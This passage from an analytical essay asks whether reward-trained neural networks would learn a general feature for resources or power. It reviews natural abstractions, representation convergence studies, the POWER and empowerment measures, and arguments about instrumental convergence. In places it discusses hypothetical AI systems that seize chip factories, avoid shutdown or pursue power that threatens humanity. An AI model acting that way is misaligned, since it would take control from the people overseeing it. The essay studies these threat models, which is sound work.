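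It also isn't clear that the theory was built for concepts like "resource." In the AXRP interview, Wentworth distinguished physical abstractions, such as a water bottle, from mathematical ones, such as information or agency. If a resource is whatever widens what an agent can do later, it sounds like a mathematical abstraction. Chan and colleagues observe that Wentworth's results don't directly cover such abstractions, although a mathematical pattern that appears often enough in the world, like the Fibonacci sequence, might become a useful physical abstraction too.

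Finally, Alice and Bob predict everything about *X*₁ and *X*₂, whereas a network trained on reward only has to get right what affects reward. If the agent in the grid could earn a point only by standing in a corner on the next step, a perfect value function would not depend on the purse.

### Objections and Wentworth's replies

Chan and colleagues stress that a representation can contain information without encoding it in a usable form. They mention one-way permutations, functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The output contains all the information in the input, but nobody can recover it. Bob could create a milder version of this problem in the grid by numbering the 64 states in scrambled order. His number would determine the purse, as the theorem requires, but a simple readout trained on that number would do badly at recovering the coin count. Wentworth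 agreed completely with this criticism and said that it had become his main line of work. It matters here because the dispute is about which features a network has, not what a reader with unlimited computing power could deduce from them.

The critique also points out that redundancy can depend on the choice of variables. If two particles are always on the same side of a line, their positions carry redundant information, but the redundancy can disappear if the pair is described by its center of mass and the distance between the particles. Wentworth replied that physical influence is local, which gives a strongly preferred way to divide the world into regions of space and time. One of the critics remained doubtful, since physicists use centers of mass all the time. This objection has less force against the purse than against the general theory, because splitting experience into now and later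 seems fairly uncontroversial for an agent that acts and then sees what happens.

Another complaint was that the early theorems dealt with infinite distances. Wentworth's "telephone theorem" implies that the only information relevant arbitrarily far away is information passed along almost perfectly. But a gear's speed matters to someone a few feet away, even though it doesn't matter to anyone in another galaxy. Similarly, once the agent starts spending, the amount in its purse matters for a while but not indefinitely. Wentworth accepted this complaint too, and the error bounds in the 2025 paper largely address it.

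He also broadly accepted that no theorem yet showed that trained or evolved systems would use natural abstractions. Wentworth and Lorell's intuition is that a system with a bottleneck somewhere between input and prediction will often end up with a natural latent, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates. They add that this wasn't the main focus of their paper.

What counts as natural may also depend on the observer. Martín Soto argued to Wentworth that pressure summarizes a gas well only for someone who cares about the gas in bulk, and is useless to someone who wants to know where a particular particle is. Wentworth replied that the motion of a gas is chaotic, so without impossibly precise measurements, nobody can predict where the particle will be later any better than pressure, volume and temperature allow. He concluded that the summary is the same for both people,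 but conceded that what counts as natural depends on what an agent can observe.

His reply about goals returns to resources. Some games don't reveal how to win until late, but it still makes sense to accumulate resources, gather information and build general-purpose tools early on. Agents trained on such tasks would benefit from learning abstractions that serve many goals. The maze with two locked rooms in the previous section is a similar case. The reply is good, but it depends on the training tasks being like these.

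The essay *Abstractions are not Natural* gives an example in which two systems develop different concepts because their goals differ. Both play on a 6-by-6 grid of black and white pixels, with a cursor that can flip any pixel. One scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, the other for making a white rim around a black middle. The essay predicts that if both have to keep their programs short, the first will develop the concepts "top half" and "bottom half" and the second will develop "rim" and "middle". A reply in the comments argues that the natural abstraction hypothesis can hold even for systems with very different goals, as long as those goals reward fairly general abilities and the systems actually acquire them. According to the reply, narrow or weak systems may use only some of the natural abstractions.

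Nothing in the pixel game is scarce. Suppose instead that each flip uses ink from a small pot, and that the systems learn how much each pixel is worth only as the game goes on. Both systems then do better if they keep track of the remaining ink, even though they still divide the grid differently. This is a very clear case for convergence on a resource, but it again involves only one resource in one world.

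The skeptic's strongest objection comes from Charlie Steiner, who calls the problem laziness. Once a neural network has found one way to solve a problem, it gets no extra reward for finding another, so it may never learn an abstraction that would have been useful. Steiner accepts that some tasks can't be done without certain abstractions, but suspects that these are very basic ones like "discrete object". Wentworth responded that natural abstractions should be the ones that distributed systems converge on under local selection pressure, which is a stronger condition than being useful but a weaker one than being necessary.

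That clarifies the claim but doesn't show that it holds for resources. A network with good separate features for keys and balances already plays both games well, so a general feature would help only if it reduced storage or provided the head starts described earlier.

### Do networks converge in practice?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They held that neural networks' internal representations become more alike as the networks grow more capable, even when one network is trained on images and another on text, because they all approach the same statistical model of reality. A typical test gives a vision network a set of pictures and a language network the matching captions, then finds each item's ten nearest neighbors in each network and counts how many the two lists share.

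Later work has weakened some of this evidence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some similarity scores rise simply because networks get wider and deeper. They shuffled which caption went with which picture to measure how much similarity arises by chance, and counted only the similarity above that level. With this correction, the correlation between the language model's capability and CKA (centered kernel alignment), a common global score, fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks share which items are close together but not the overall layout. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, counter that the drop can come from how the correction handles the best-matching pair of layers, so global convergence is still an open question.

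Even the neighbor result has limits. According to *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), overlap between vision and language falls as the pool of items grows, and the networks agree on coarse groupings but much less on the fine ordering within a class. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a comparison of language models, untrained networks were more alike than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612 on CKA), which suggests that a good part of the resemblance comes from shared architecture. The remaining convergence was mostly in how the models process input and didn't extend to the steps from there to a decision. By contrast, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, while granting that there is no consensus on what the networks converge to.

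These tests compare how two networks represent the same items, such as a scene shown to one as a picture and to the other as a caption, so the networks have common observables in much the sense that Wentworth and Lorell's theorem requires. But a high score would not by itself show that either network represents resources as a general kind. A vision network and a language network could match perfectly in how they represent every key and every wallet without either one representing keys as similar to wallets.

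The convergence involves more than appearances. In *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, He, Trott and Khosla (2025) found that turning pictures gray or rotating them by 15 degrees barely reduced alignment between vision and language models. Alignment dropped when they removed either the objects or their surroundings. Scrambling the words of the captions also reduced it, at least when the language model's representations were predicted from the vision model's. So the shared part includes something about how things in a scene relate, but that is still very different from what a thing would let an agent do.

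Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) get closer in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, which studies world models, networks that predict what an environment will do next given an action. They trained predictors in five simulated environments, including a maze and a block-pushing task, and varied the fixed vision network that supplied each predictor's input. With several quite different vision networks, the predictors grew more alike over training. Their similarity usually fell at first and then recovered, so it wasn't simply inherited from the vision networks. A predictor built on a ResNet, an older type of vision network, never converged with the others. Because world models have to represent the effects of actions, they could in principle learn what a key does, but the study only compared models of the same environment.

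*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) provides the best evidence that varied tasks push networks toward a common representation. Park trained small language-model-style networks on questions about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them or whether two lines between cities cross. Park identified the cities only by arbitrary code numbers and never gave the networks coordinates. Networks trained on a single type of question arranged the cities in very different ways, but the arrangements were much more alike after training on two or three types, even between networks that had no type of question in common. This fits one of Huh and colleagues' explanations, that fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for few.

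For resources, that would favor the general feature as the number of tasks grows. But Park's tasks all concerned the same cities, so a single map could serve them all, and it is far from clear that mazes, banks and chess have a common map. In his next experiment, Park added 100 invented cities to a network that had already learned all seven types of question, and taught it about them mainly through one type. When that type was angles, the network could also use the new cities in the other tasks, but when it was distances, it could use them only for distances. A network that learned about a new resource through a single task might have the same trouble connecting it to what it already represents.

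Agents that learn from reward may converge less than predictors do. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (2026) compared two standard training methods on the same tasks. Agents that learned to predict value treated situations alike when their rewards and consequences matched after the actions were relabeled. Agents whose training directly adjusted their choices treated situations alike, roughly speaking, when they called for the same action. A resource category based on consequences seems to suit the value-predicting agents better.

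Only one of these findings is about a role. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) studied transformers trained to learn new grid worlds quickly from recent experience. The worlds had the same layout but different sensory input, and the reward was in a random place each time. As the networks gathered experience in a world, their internal representations of its goal became more like those of goals in other worlds, though they weren't explicitly trained to do this. "Goal" is a role, since any cell can be the goal, whatever it looks like. The result shows that reward-trained networks can represent a role across settings that differ in raw input. But the worlds all shared a layout, and a goal is where the reward is, so it has a direct link to reward that a key or a permission lacks.

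## Is there one quantity of power or freedom to represent?

Networks can only converge on a common variable if there is one. For resources and options, the obvious candidate is a number that measures how much an agent can do from its current situation, whatever its goals. Keys, money, permissions and open diagonals in chess would then belong together because they all raise that number. Researchers have defined such numbers precisely, but how they rank particular situations depends a good deal on assumptions about the agent's goals and abilities.

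### Average value over many goals

The measure in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, written POWER, is how well an agent could do on average if its goal were a random draw. The goal is a reward function *R*, which gives a reward to each state, and a distribution 𝒟 specifies how probable each reward function is. Then

$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big],$$

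where *V\**<sub>*R*</sub>(*s*, γ) is the discounted reward that the best possible behavior would collect from state *s* if *R* were the goal. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for already being in *s*, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose an agent can go to state A, which leads to a choice of three end states, or to state B, which leads to a choice of two others. Once it enters an end state, it stays there and collects the same reward at every step. POWER is then the expected reward of the best end state the agent can reach. If each end state's reward is drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, the best of *n* draws averages *n*/(*n* + 1), so POWER is 0.75 at A and about 0.67 at B.

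Now let the reward of one of B's end states range uniformly from 0 to 2. Half of the time it exceeds 1, so it certainly beats its neighbor, and it averages 1.5. The other half of the time it is an ordinary draw between 0 and 1, and the better of B's two end states averages 2/3. B is therefore worth

$$\tfrac12\cdot 1.5+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23\approx 1.08.$$

B now beats A, although every path and end state is the same as before. The share of possible reward functions that favor going to A falls from 60% to 30%.

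*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* acknowledges that POWER is sensitive to the choice of distribution, so it compares states across all the ways of rearranging which states get which rewards. In the example, the wider range could have fallen on any of the five end states. A has more POWER in the three cases where it falls on one of A's end states, and B has more in the other two. The general theorem is that if the options at one state include a relabeled copy of the options at another, at least as many rearrangements favor the first state as favor the second.

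But this result is about a large collection of possible reward functions, while a network trains on one particular mix of tasks. If that mix is like the second version of the example, learning to prefer A would be a mistake.

POWER also assumes perfect play. An appendix to the same paper gives the example of a lottery, where some policy picks the winning ticket but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win. The appendix also describes a state that leads to three end states, two of which each require one exact action out of 10^(10^10). An agent that learns by trial and error won't find those actions in any reasonable time. If A were such a state, the agent could in practice reach only one end state from it, worth 0.5 on average, and would do better at B. If it later learned how to reach the other two, A would be better again. Two networks of different skill in the same world could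 therefore rank A and B differently and both be right.

### Counting what an agent's actions can change

Another measure, empowerment, leaves goals out altogether. As Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, explain, it is the most information that an agent's actions can carry about what the agent later senses:

$$\mathfrak{E}(s)=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S'\mid s).$$

Here *A* is a sequence of actions, *S′* is a later sensor reading, and *I* is mutual information, the average number of bits of information that one provides about the other. The maximum is over all ways of choosing actions, so the measure depends on what the agent could do rather than what it does. In a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. Empowerment is therefore log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits for A and 1 bit for B, whatever the rewards.

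| How one compares the two states | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| POWER, all rewards from 0 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| POWER, one of B's end states from 0 to 2 | 0.75 | 1.08 |
| Average reward if the agent can find only one of A's end states | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Empowerment in bits, with either range of rewards | 1.58 | 1.00 |

This stability makes empowerment look like a good basis for a general feature. Salge and colleagues mention that the same formula applies to money in a bank account, social status among chimpanzees and the concentration of sugar around a bacterium.

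However, one has to choose how far ahead to look and what the sensor registers. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that an agent need not care about its entire future state, and treats the sensor as selecting the parts the agent seeks to control. If the agent chooses its moves on the four-by-four grid from the previous section, it can reach four cells in one step from the middle (2 bits), but only three from a corner, counting the corner itself (1.58 bits). In six steps, it can reach any of the 16 cells from either position, so both give 4 bits.

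If the sensor registers only the agent's cell, the coins in the agent's purse add nothing to its empowerment over any number of steps. With a sensor that registers only purchases, empowerment is higher for a full purse than an empty one, and being in a central cell adds nothing. Empowerment can measure money, room to move, or both, but someone first has to decide which changes matter, and that is a lot like choosing goals.

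Without some such decision, empowerment counts influence that nobody wants. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a person who has one of four possible goals and three steps in which to act, and a robot that controls what the person's actions can affect. The robot can either let the person flip any of seven switches while it blocks progress toward every goal, or freeze the switches and let the person reach whichever goal they have. The first option gives the person 9 bits of empowerment, because eight choices at each of three steps (seven switches, or none) make 512 possible histories. The second gives only 3.7 bits.

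That example is designed to make the measures disagree, and they agree better in ordinary cases. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 1,000 random environments of 50 states each, in which every outcome was a possible goal. They ranked the states by empowerment and by how reliably a person could attain the various goals. The two rankings correlated at 0.58, where 1 means an identical order. A network feature that roughly tracked one of these quantities would therefore often roughly track the other. But the measures agreed less as the number of outcomes and actions grew, and the settings that worry safety researchers have enormous numbers of both.

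### Three meanings of "power"

People who predict that AI systems will want power usually mean something more concrete, such as money, energy or influence. In *Robustness and Resource Control*, Levinstein and Rushing (2023) distinguish three meanings of "power".

One kind of power is *resource control*, the ability to allocate or withhold things that matter to humanity, including other people's work. The president of the United States has a lot of it. Another is *goal robustness*, being well placed to achieve a particular goal even if circumstances change. If two people are taking a bus to the airport and only one has money for a taxi in case the bus breaks down, that person has more power in this sense. The third is *goal-agnostic power*, being well placed to achieve a wide variety of goals. This kind is the closest of the three to POWER, and it depends on an observer's uncertainty about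 what the agent wants.

Resource control is defined in terms of human needs. Levinstein and Rushing remark that controlling one of Jupiter's moons might be crucial for some goals but wouldn't decide humanity's fate, as controlling all the iron on Earth would. This fits the skeptic's view that resources are a category for human observers. Robustness, by contrast, depends only on the agent and its surroundings, so keeping track of it would be useful to a network that plans.

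Levinstein and Rushing think a capable AI system with distant goals would predictably seek robustness, because unexpected events can disrupt plans. But what provides robustness depends on the agent's goal and abilities. Money is useful for many purposes but not especially for becoming a Catholic monk, and a car does much more to get you to work on time if you can drive.

For the same reasons, robustness need not lead to resource control. Gaining control has drawbacks, and some other plan may be more reliable. A great mathematician would cross the street for an extra $10 million but might not give up years of mathematics to get rich. Being president would get in the way of playing professional baseball.

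An AI system whose goal was to calculate digits of π would need chips, so it might try to seize the chip factories. But it might find it safer to make sure the economy could make chips, improve their designs and recover from disasters. Its plan would then be robust even though people still ran the factories.

Levinstein and Rushing still think such systems could be dangerous. A system might take control if it saw people as a threat to its survival, or if it needed large amounts of a raw material that people also need. They personally estimate a 25% chance that an advanced system would pursue power in a way that poses an existential threat.

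Whether something is a resource depends on goals in the same way. A single-use key that fits two doors is a resource in the strict sense only if the agent might want what is behind either door. So a feature for "resource" would have to depend on the agent's possible goals, and could respond to quite different objects in agents with different goals.

### When options have no ranking

Perhaps we can compare power without referring to goals, by counting one position as more powerful than another only if it lets the agent do everything the other does and more. Tarsney proves a result that supports this approach for such comparisons. He describes each position by the set of lotteries it makes available, where a lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes. If one position's set includes all of another's and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose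 the larger set. ("Randomly generated" here means roughly that no outcome is more likely than another to be valued, and that no pattern of preferences is ruled out.) If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Under heavy idealization, extra money might extend the set in this way.

Most choices open some possibilities and close others, so usually neither of two options leaves open everything the other does. Tarsney also proves that no rule can rank every pair of positions and still predict what agents with randomly generated goals will tend to choose.

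To illustrate his proof, suppose a company will send a worker to one of four cities, and the worker can either veto one city or request one. A veto gives each of the other three cities a 1/3 chance. A request gives the chosen city a 1/2 chance and each of the others a 1/6 chance. A worker who would be happy in all but one city should veto that city, because this guarantees a happy result, while a request leaves a 1/6 chance of the bad city. A worker who would be happy in only one city should request it, because a request gives a 1/2 chance of going there, compared with 1/3 for a veto.

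Tarsney calls these agents easy to please and hard to please. No single ranking of the veto and the request by power predicts both agents' choices. Training could push networks toward either preference. Something like a veto is more useful to a network that learns to drive, where most outcomes are fine and a few are disasters, while something like a request is more useful to one that has to find the only exit from a maze.

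Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is an exception, because it is at least as good as any other position for every goal. Power that comes close is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks that agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power are easier to predict, unless they already have very good prospects or would have to give up a great deal to get it. If future AI systems instead operate in a world of many powerful actors, where nobody can get close to absolute power, the general argument may be of relatively little use in predicting what they do.

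Near-absolute power may be more common in training than in the wider world, because training environments are often small. In a game where outcomes differ only in which room the agent ends up in, a master key gives it complete control. A network could learn to value the master key there whatever goals the designers set. But this example again involves only one resource in one environment.

### From useful to wanted

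Even a well-defined measure of power might not predict what agents will do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that standard statements of instrumental convergence conflate two claims. *Goal Realization* is the claim that certain things would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if there were no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law also matter.

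The argument that power-seeking AI would cause a catastrophe needs a third, even stronger claim, that agents would pursue enough power to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad argues that the leading arguments don't establish this claim.

Part of the trouble is that an agent seeking POWER, in the theorems' sense, puts itself in a better position to achieve its goals, which could include saving the whales. Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about actual agents by rearranging reward functions. Someone might value helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. We can swap those numbers, but it doesn't follow that this person could easily have had the swapped values. Neither upbringing nor training produces values at random. The objection seems right to me as a point about counting. In the example above, A wins in three cases out of five, but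 that doesn't give a 60% chance that a trained network will prefer A.

Another of Thorstad's objections bears on whether there is a definite quantity to represent. Thorstad replaces an agent's shutdown state with "Dreamland," a large network of states in which the agent can only do harmless things like count sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but never leave. If Dreamland has 99 states with independent uniform rewards, its POWER is 0.99, well above the original values of A and B. But if the agent values all 99 states alike, they amount to a single state with a POWER of 0.5.

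Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If most agents would prefer Dreamland, designers could make them harmless by offering it to them. If a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much the same, we can't learn much from counting states about whether it would avoid shutdown either.

A defender can answer that designers don't assign a separate reward to every state. They reward features, such as dots eaten or touchdowns scored, and states that share all the rewarded features should count as one. This answers the sheep example, but it also makes the number of options depend on which features matter. Nobody can then calculate an agent's power from a list of states alone and expect every network to arrive at the same number.

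### What would a network need?

Despite these problems, there may still be something for a network to learn. When one set of options includes another, the two can be compared without any assumptions about goals, and such cases are common within each kind of resource. An agent with two keys can do whatever it could do with only one of them. An account with $100 allows everything that an account with $50 does, provided the agent can leave the rest unspent. Permission to read and change a file includes permission to read it.

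One kind of resource usually doesn't make possible everything that another kind does. A key and $50, for example, each allow something that the other doesn't. A network could still have a shared feature that meant "I can now do strictly more than before," without any common scale for keys and dollars. That feature might be enough to make the network pick up an unfamiliar resource when it had to give up nothing in return, but it wouldn't determine how much the network should give up for one.

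Chess seldom allows even this kind of comparison. A pawn move that opens a bishop's diagonal can't be undone, and the pawn no longer guards the squares it guarded before. Delay can also matter. In an example from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, one state leads to every end state that another does, plus one more, and has a higher POWER (0.75 against 0.67). Yet with random rewards, going to the first state is best only a third of the time, because it is a detour on the way to the end states they share.

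The other reply is that a network doesn't need a measure that is neutral between all possible goals. Its mix of training tasks and its abilities are already given, so averaging over them requires no arbitrary choice. In the maze with two locked rooms, where the agent learns only later which prize counts, an unused key was worth 1 and an open left room was worth 1/2. Each number is the best achievable reward averaged over the possible goals, which is POWER apart from discounting and scaling. An ordinary value function will therefore learn a version of power whenever training reveals goals late enough, even if nobody has defined power for it.

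This preserves the quantity but makes it less general. A network trained on the first version of the fork should learn to prefer A, and one trained on the second should learn to prefer B. Wentworth's *f*(*X*), the summary on which distant parts of the world depend, also differs from world to world. Two networks could each have learned something that deserves to be called "power" and still differ in whether they treat a new resource as worth having.

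A single network might store what it learns about mazes and markets in one shared feature or in two unrelated ones. Which it does depends on how training shapes its features, not on the definitions.

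## Which features does training on reward pick out?

Even if the world contains a compact pattern worth learning, such as a natural latent, a network may never learn it. Turner debated this with Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, in an online comment thread. Turner claimed that most reward functions lead to agents with strong convergent instrumental goals. Ngo replied that it depends on how the agent develops. He argued that an agent that was already highly intelligent and could make long-term plans would probably acquire such goals if it were then trained on a random reward function. But a network starting from random weights, he argued, would probably get stuck early, at a point where no small change improves its score, and never learn to conceptualize goals.

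Ngo also described a hypothetical case in which networks are very good at learning rules of conduct but very bad at weighing consequences, because gradient descent (training by many small weight changes that each reduce the error) has trouble producing a working planner. Agents trained on almost any reward function could then do well without any convergent instrumental goals. In a maze, such an agent might follow the rule "pick up keys" without representing what keys are for.

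Turner agreed that the path of training matters, but he defended the study of optimal policies, the best possible behavior for a given reward. He argued that they are easier to theorize about and that people often use algorithms that provably converge to them. He admitted that the proofs cover methods that store a separate entry for every situation, which nobody uses for serious work. Ngo answered that the best policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex, and that a perfect table of moves is a cheat sheet, not a skill. Turner later wrote that Ngo had been "very right" and that ignoring him had been a serious error. He still thinks the power-seeking theorems imply something interesting about the goals inside an agent that plans using its own concepts, but not about optimal policies for a reward function.

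Given that concession, we can't use the theorems to determine whether the agent will have a concept of "resource". Ngo's worry about random weights applies best to game-playing agents, since today's language models are trained on a vast amount of text before any training on reward.

Networks that start from raw input form abstractions of some kind. *On the necessity of abstraction* (Konidaris, 2019) shows three chessboards that look very different but hold the same position. A robot that plays on all three has to reduce its camera images to the same 64 squares, a description that programmers gave directly to the chess program AlphaZero. Konidaris thinks deep networks probably succeed partly by making such reductions, because their choices depend only on the last of many layers of processing. But the abstractions he describes are specific to a problem. The robot needs one for chess and another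 for scheduling a flight, and his argument doesn't imply that the two have anything in common.

### Expected reward without resources

A network could learn many local features or one general feature, but it could also represent how much reward it expects and have no variable for resources.

Computer scientists study this possibility with state abstractions, rules for treating several situations as one. Li, Walsh and Littman sorted these rules into five types in 2006, according to what each preserves. One type preserves the optimal action values. Let *Q\**(*s*, *a*) be the discounted reward that an agent can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and acts perfectly afterward. The rule may merge two situations if

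$$Q^*(s_1,a)=Q^*(s_2,a)\quad\text{for every action } a.$$

Suppose a corridor ends in a door with a reward of 1 behind it. The agent can step forward, step back or wait, and γ is 0.9. In one situation the agent stands at the locked door with a key, and the door opens by itself for anyone with a key. In the other the agent has no key, but the door is already open. Stepping forward is worth 1 in both situations, waiting is worth 0.9 and stepping back is worth 0.81. A network that treats the two situations as identical loses nothing, although the agent has a resource in only one of them.

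*Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, restates the main guarantees. An agent that plans with this abstraction still finds the best behavior for the original task, and so does an agent that plans with a looser abstraction that preserves only the best action and its value. If the abstraction preserves the best action but not its value, planning can fail to find the best behavior.

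Their example is a small grid in which the agent also has a color and a counter, both numbers it can raise at will. The agent always loses 1 point for raising the counter, and it loses more points for raising the color the higher the color already is. Neither helps it reach the goal. The rule that preserves all action values drops the counter but keeps the color, because the color affects how many points the agent loses by raising it. The looser rule drops both. A bank balance in a game with nothing to buy would be like the counter. The agent could observe and even increase it but would have no reason to represent it.

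Some agents also learn a model of their environment and use it to plan, so one might expect them to track resources more faithfully. They don't have to. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent with limited capacity should model only what helps it compute values. For a policy π and a function *v* that assigns a value to each situation, one step of planning computes

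$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[r+\gamma\,v(s')\big],$$

where the agent chooses its action according to π. A model is value equivalent to the real environment, for a given set of policies and functions, if it produces the same result for all of them. It may be wrong about everything else. Grimm and colleagues see this principle behind the success of several systems, including MuZero, which learned chess and other games without receiving the rules. A planner of this kind could play chess very well and have no internal variable for an open diagonal.

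How much such a model can leave out depends on the sets. If no function in the set depends on the purse, the model can ignore the purse. Adding one function that assigns a higher value to a fuller purse forces the model to predict how each action changes the amount of money. If the set contains every possible function, the model can leave nothing out, because for each situation there is a function that is 1 in that situation and 0 everywhere else, and getting that function right means predicting exactly how often the situation comes next. Training on more goals therefore makes the third outcome less likely by forcing the model to include more facts, but the model can still include the facts about keys and the facts about money separately.

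These results describe what an agent can discard without doing worse. Actual training may keep much more, so the results show only that the third outcome is possible.

### Changing the goal

While the reward stays behind the door, we can't tell from behavior whether the network has a variable for the key. Suppose the designers now move the reward to a trader, who gives 1 point for a key. Leaving discounting aside, having the key is now worth 1 point and standing at the open door is worth 0. A network with a feature for keys, whether local or shared, can adapt by changing the weight on that feature. A network that merged these two situations has to predict the same value for both. If it meets them equally often, its best prediction is ½, and it will be wrong about both until it learns to tell them apart.

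A second test would distinguish local features from a shared one. After the network has learned from mazes alone that keys no longer lead to reward, researchers would check whether its prediction for a bank balance has also changed.

| What the network learned | Key and open door, under the old goal | Bank balance, after keys stop paying |
|---|---|---|
| A local feature for each resource | Represented differently | Prediction unchanged |
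| A shared resource feature | Represented differently | Prediction falls |
| Expected reward only | Represented alike | Prediction may fall |

The last entry is uncertain because the network could correct its error either in the part that estimates reward from maze pictures or in later weights that every setting uses. So a falling prediction for the bank is weak evidence of a resource feature unless the first test has already ruled out a feature for expected reward.

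In *Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning*, Lehnert, Littman and Frank show in simulations how much the training objective matters when goals change. One of their tasks is a three-by-three grid in which the agent earns a point by moving right from the middle column into the right one. Moving right is always best, so an agent that only has to maximize reward can merge all nine cells into one. In that merged cell, moving right appears to earn a point at random, a third of the time. An agent that has to predict the sequence of rewards after any series of actions must distinguish the three columns, though it can still merge the rows.

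In one study, reward-maximizing abstractions failed to carry over to tasks with different rewards and different effects of actions, while reward-predictive ones succeeded. The paper's comparison is a driver who moves to a country where people shift gears with the other hand. The movements differ, but the order of the gears stays the same.

Reward prediction would also preserve a representation of resources in the two-room maze described earlier, even when only the left prize ever counts. An unused key and an open left room are then worth the same under perfect play. But if the agent tries the right-hand door first, it wastes the key if it still has one, and loses nothing if the left room is already open. A network that has to predict the results of both good and bad moves therefore has to represent the two situations differently. It might still represent the key only as a fact about this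 maze.

A network can also keep a feature without carrying over its value. Walsh and colleagues propose that an agent should take from its old tasks only a list of the variables that mattered in at least one of them. They prefer this to transferring the learned values, which earlier work had found to depend heavily on the size of the problem. A network could learn from many games to track stocks and still start each new game with no estimate of a stock's value.

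### How far would value spread?

Now suppose that the network does have a shared resource feature as well as local ones. How much value would each of them get?

Suppose the network trains in *k* settings. In each, a local feature of size 1 and a shared feature of size *c* are active, and the correct prediction is always 1. A small *c* means that the network represents the shared role only weakly. By symmetry, all the local weights have the same value, *w*. If the shared weight is *u*, the prediction in every training setting is *w* + *cu*.

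All the weights start at zero. By the learning rule from the first section, an error δ in one setting adds αδ to the local weight for that setting and αδ*c* to the shared weight. Each local weight changes only when the agent is in its own setting, whereas the shared weight changes in all *k* of them. If the agent trains equally in each, *u* is always *kcw*. Learning stops when *w* + *cu* = 1, which gives

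$$w=\frac{1}{1+kc^2},\qquad u=\frac{kc}{1+kc^2}.$$

In a new setting, the weight on the new local feature is still zero, and only the shared feature contributes. The prediction there is

$$cu=\frac{kc^2}{1+kc^2}.$$

| Training settings (*k*) | Size of shared feature (*c*) | Prediction in a new setting |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With four settings and a strong shared feature, most of the value carries over to a resource the network has never seen. Very little carries over if the feature is faint, but a hundred settings make up for that. The prediction reaches one half when the number of settings, *k*, equals 1/*c*², where *c* is the strength of the shared feature. This requires 25 settings for *c* = 0.2 and 10,000 for *c* = 0.01.

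This is a favorable case for the general want, since the resource pays off every time. If it earns nothing in half of the hundred settings, the prediction for a new one drops from 0.80 to 0.40. Competition does more damage. Suppose a second shared feature, of size *b*, is also active in every training setting. It might respond to anything that looks like progress, such as a rising number on the screen. If a new setting has the resource but not the sign of progress, the prediction is

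$$\frac{kc^2}{1+k(b^2+c^2)}.$$

With *k* = 100, *c* = 0.2 and *b* = 1, it comes to about 0.04. The network has learned a value that applies very broadly, but almost none of that value is attached to resources.

The calculation assumes that the shared feature already exists. If *c* is zero, the number of settings makes no difference, and most skeptics about a general want would say that *c* is zero or close to it.

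Real networks also adjust their features during training, which helps the other side. We can model this by making each local contribution, and the shared one, the product of two trainable weights, one that sets the size of the feature and one that turns it into a prediction. Both weights start at 0.1 for the local features and at 0.001 for the shared one. While errors remain, each weight grows in proportion to the other in its pair, and the shared pair grows *k* times as fast as a local pair. After training in two settings, the shared feature contributes only 0.01 to the prediction in a new one. It contributes 0.71 after training in four settings and 0.94 after eight.

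A very faint general feature can therefore come to dominate after surprisingly few settings. But if the shared weights start at exactly zero, they never grow, so something in the network must already respond, however weakly, to the role that keys and balances have in common, and in the same direction for both.

### Easy features and reliable features

Several experiments have compared features that are easy for a network to extract with features that predict the right answer better. Their results are evidence against a network learning a general resource feature, at least early in training.

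In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained networks on artificial data in which they controlled how well each feature predicted the correct label. When two features predicted it equally well, the networks mostly represented one of them, which tended to be the one that a simple readout could recover before training. In some cases, an easy but weakly predictive feature suppressed a harder, more predictive one. Training only partly suppressed irrelevant features. A network that needs only expected reward may therefore still encode some information about how many keys the agent has, so a successful readout of the number of keys wouldn't rule out the third outcome.

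*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separated the two properties more systematically, calling them predictivity (how reliably a feature indicates the label) and availability (how easily the network can extract it from the input). The paper used classification tasks in which one feature was more predictive and another was more available. Linear models showed relatively little bias toward the more available feature, but adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias.

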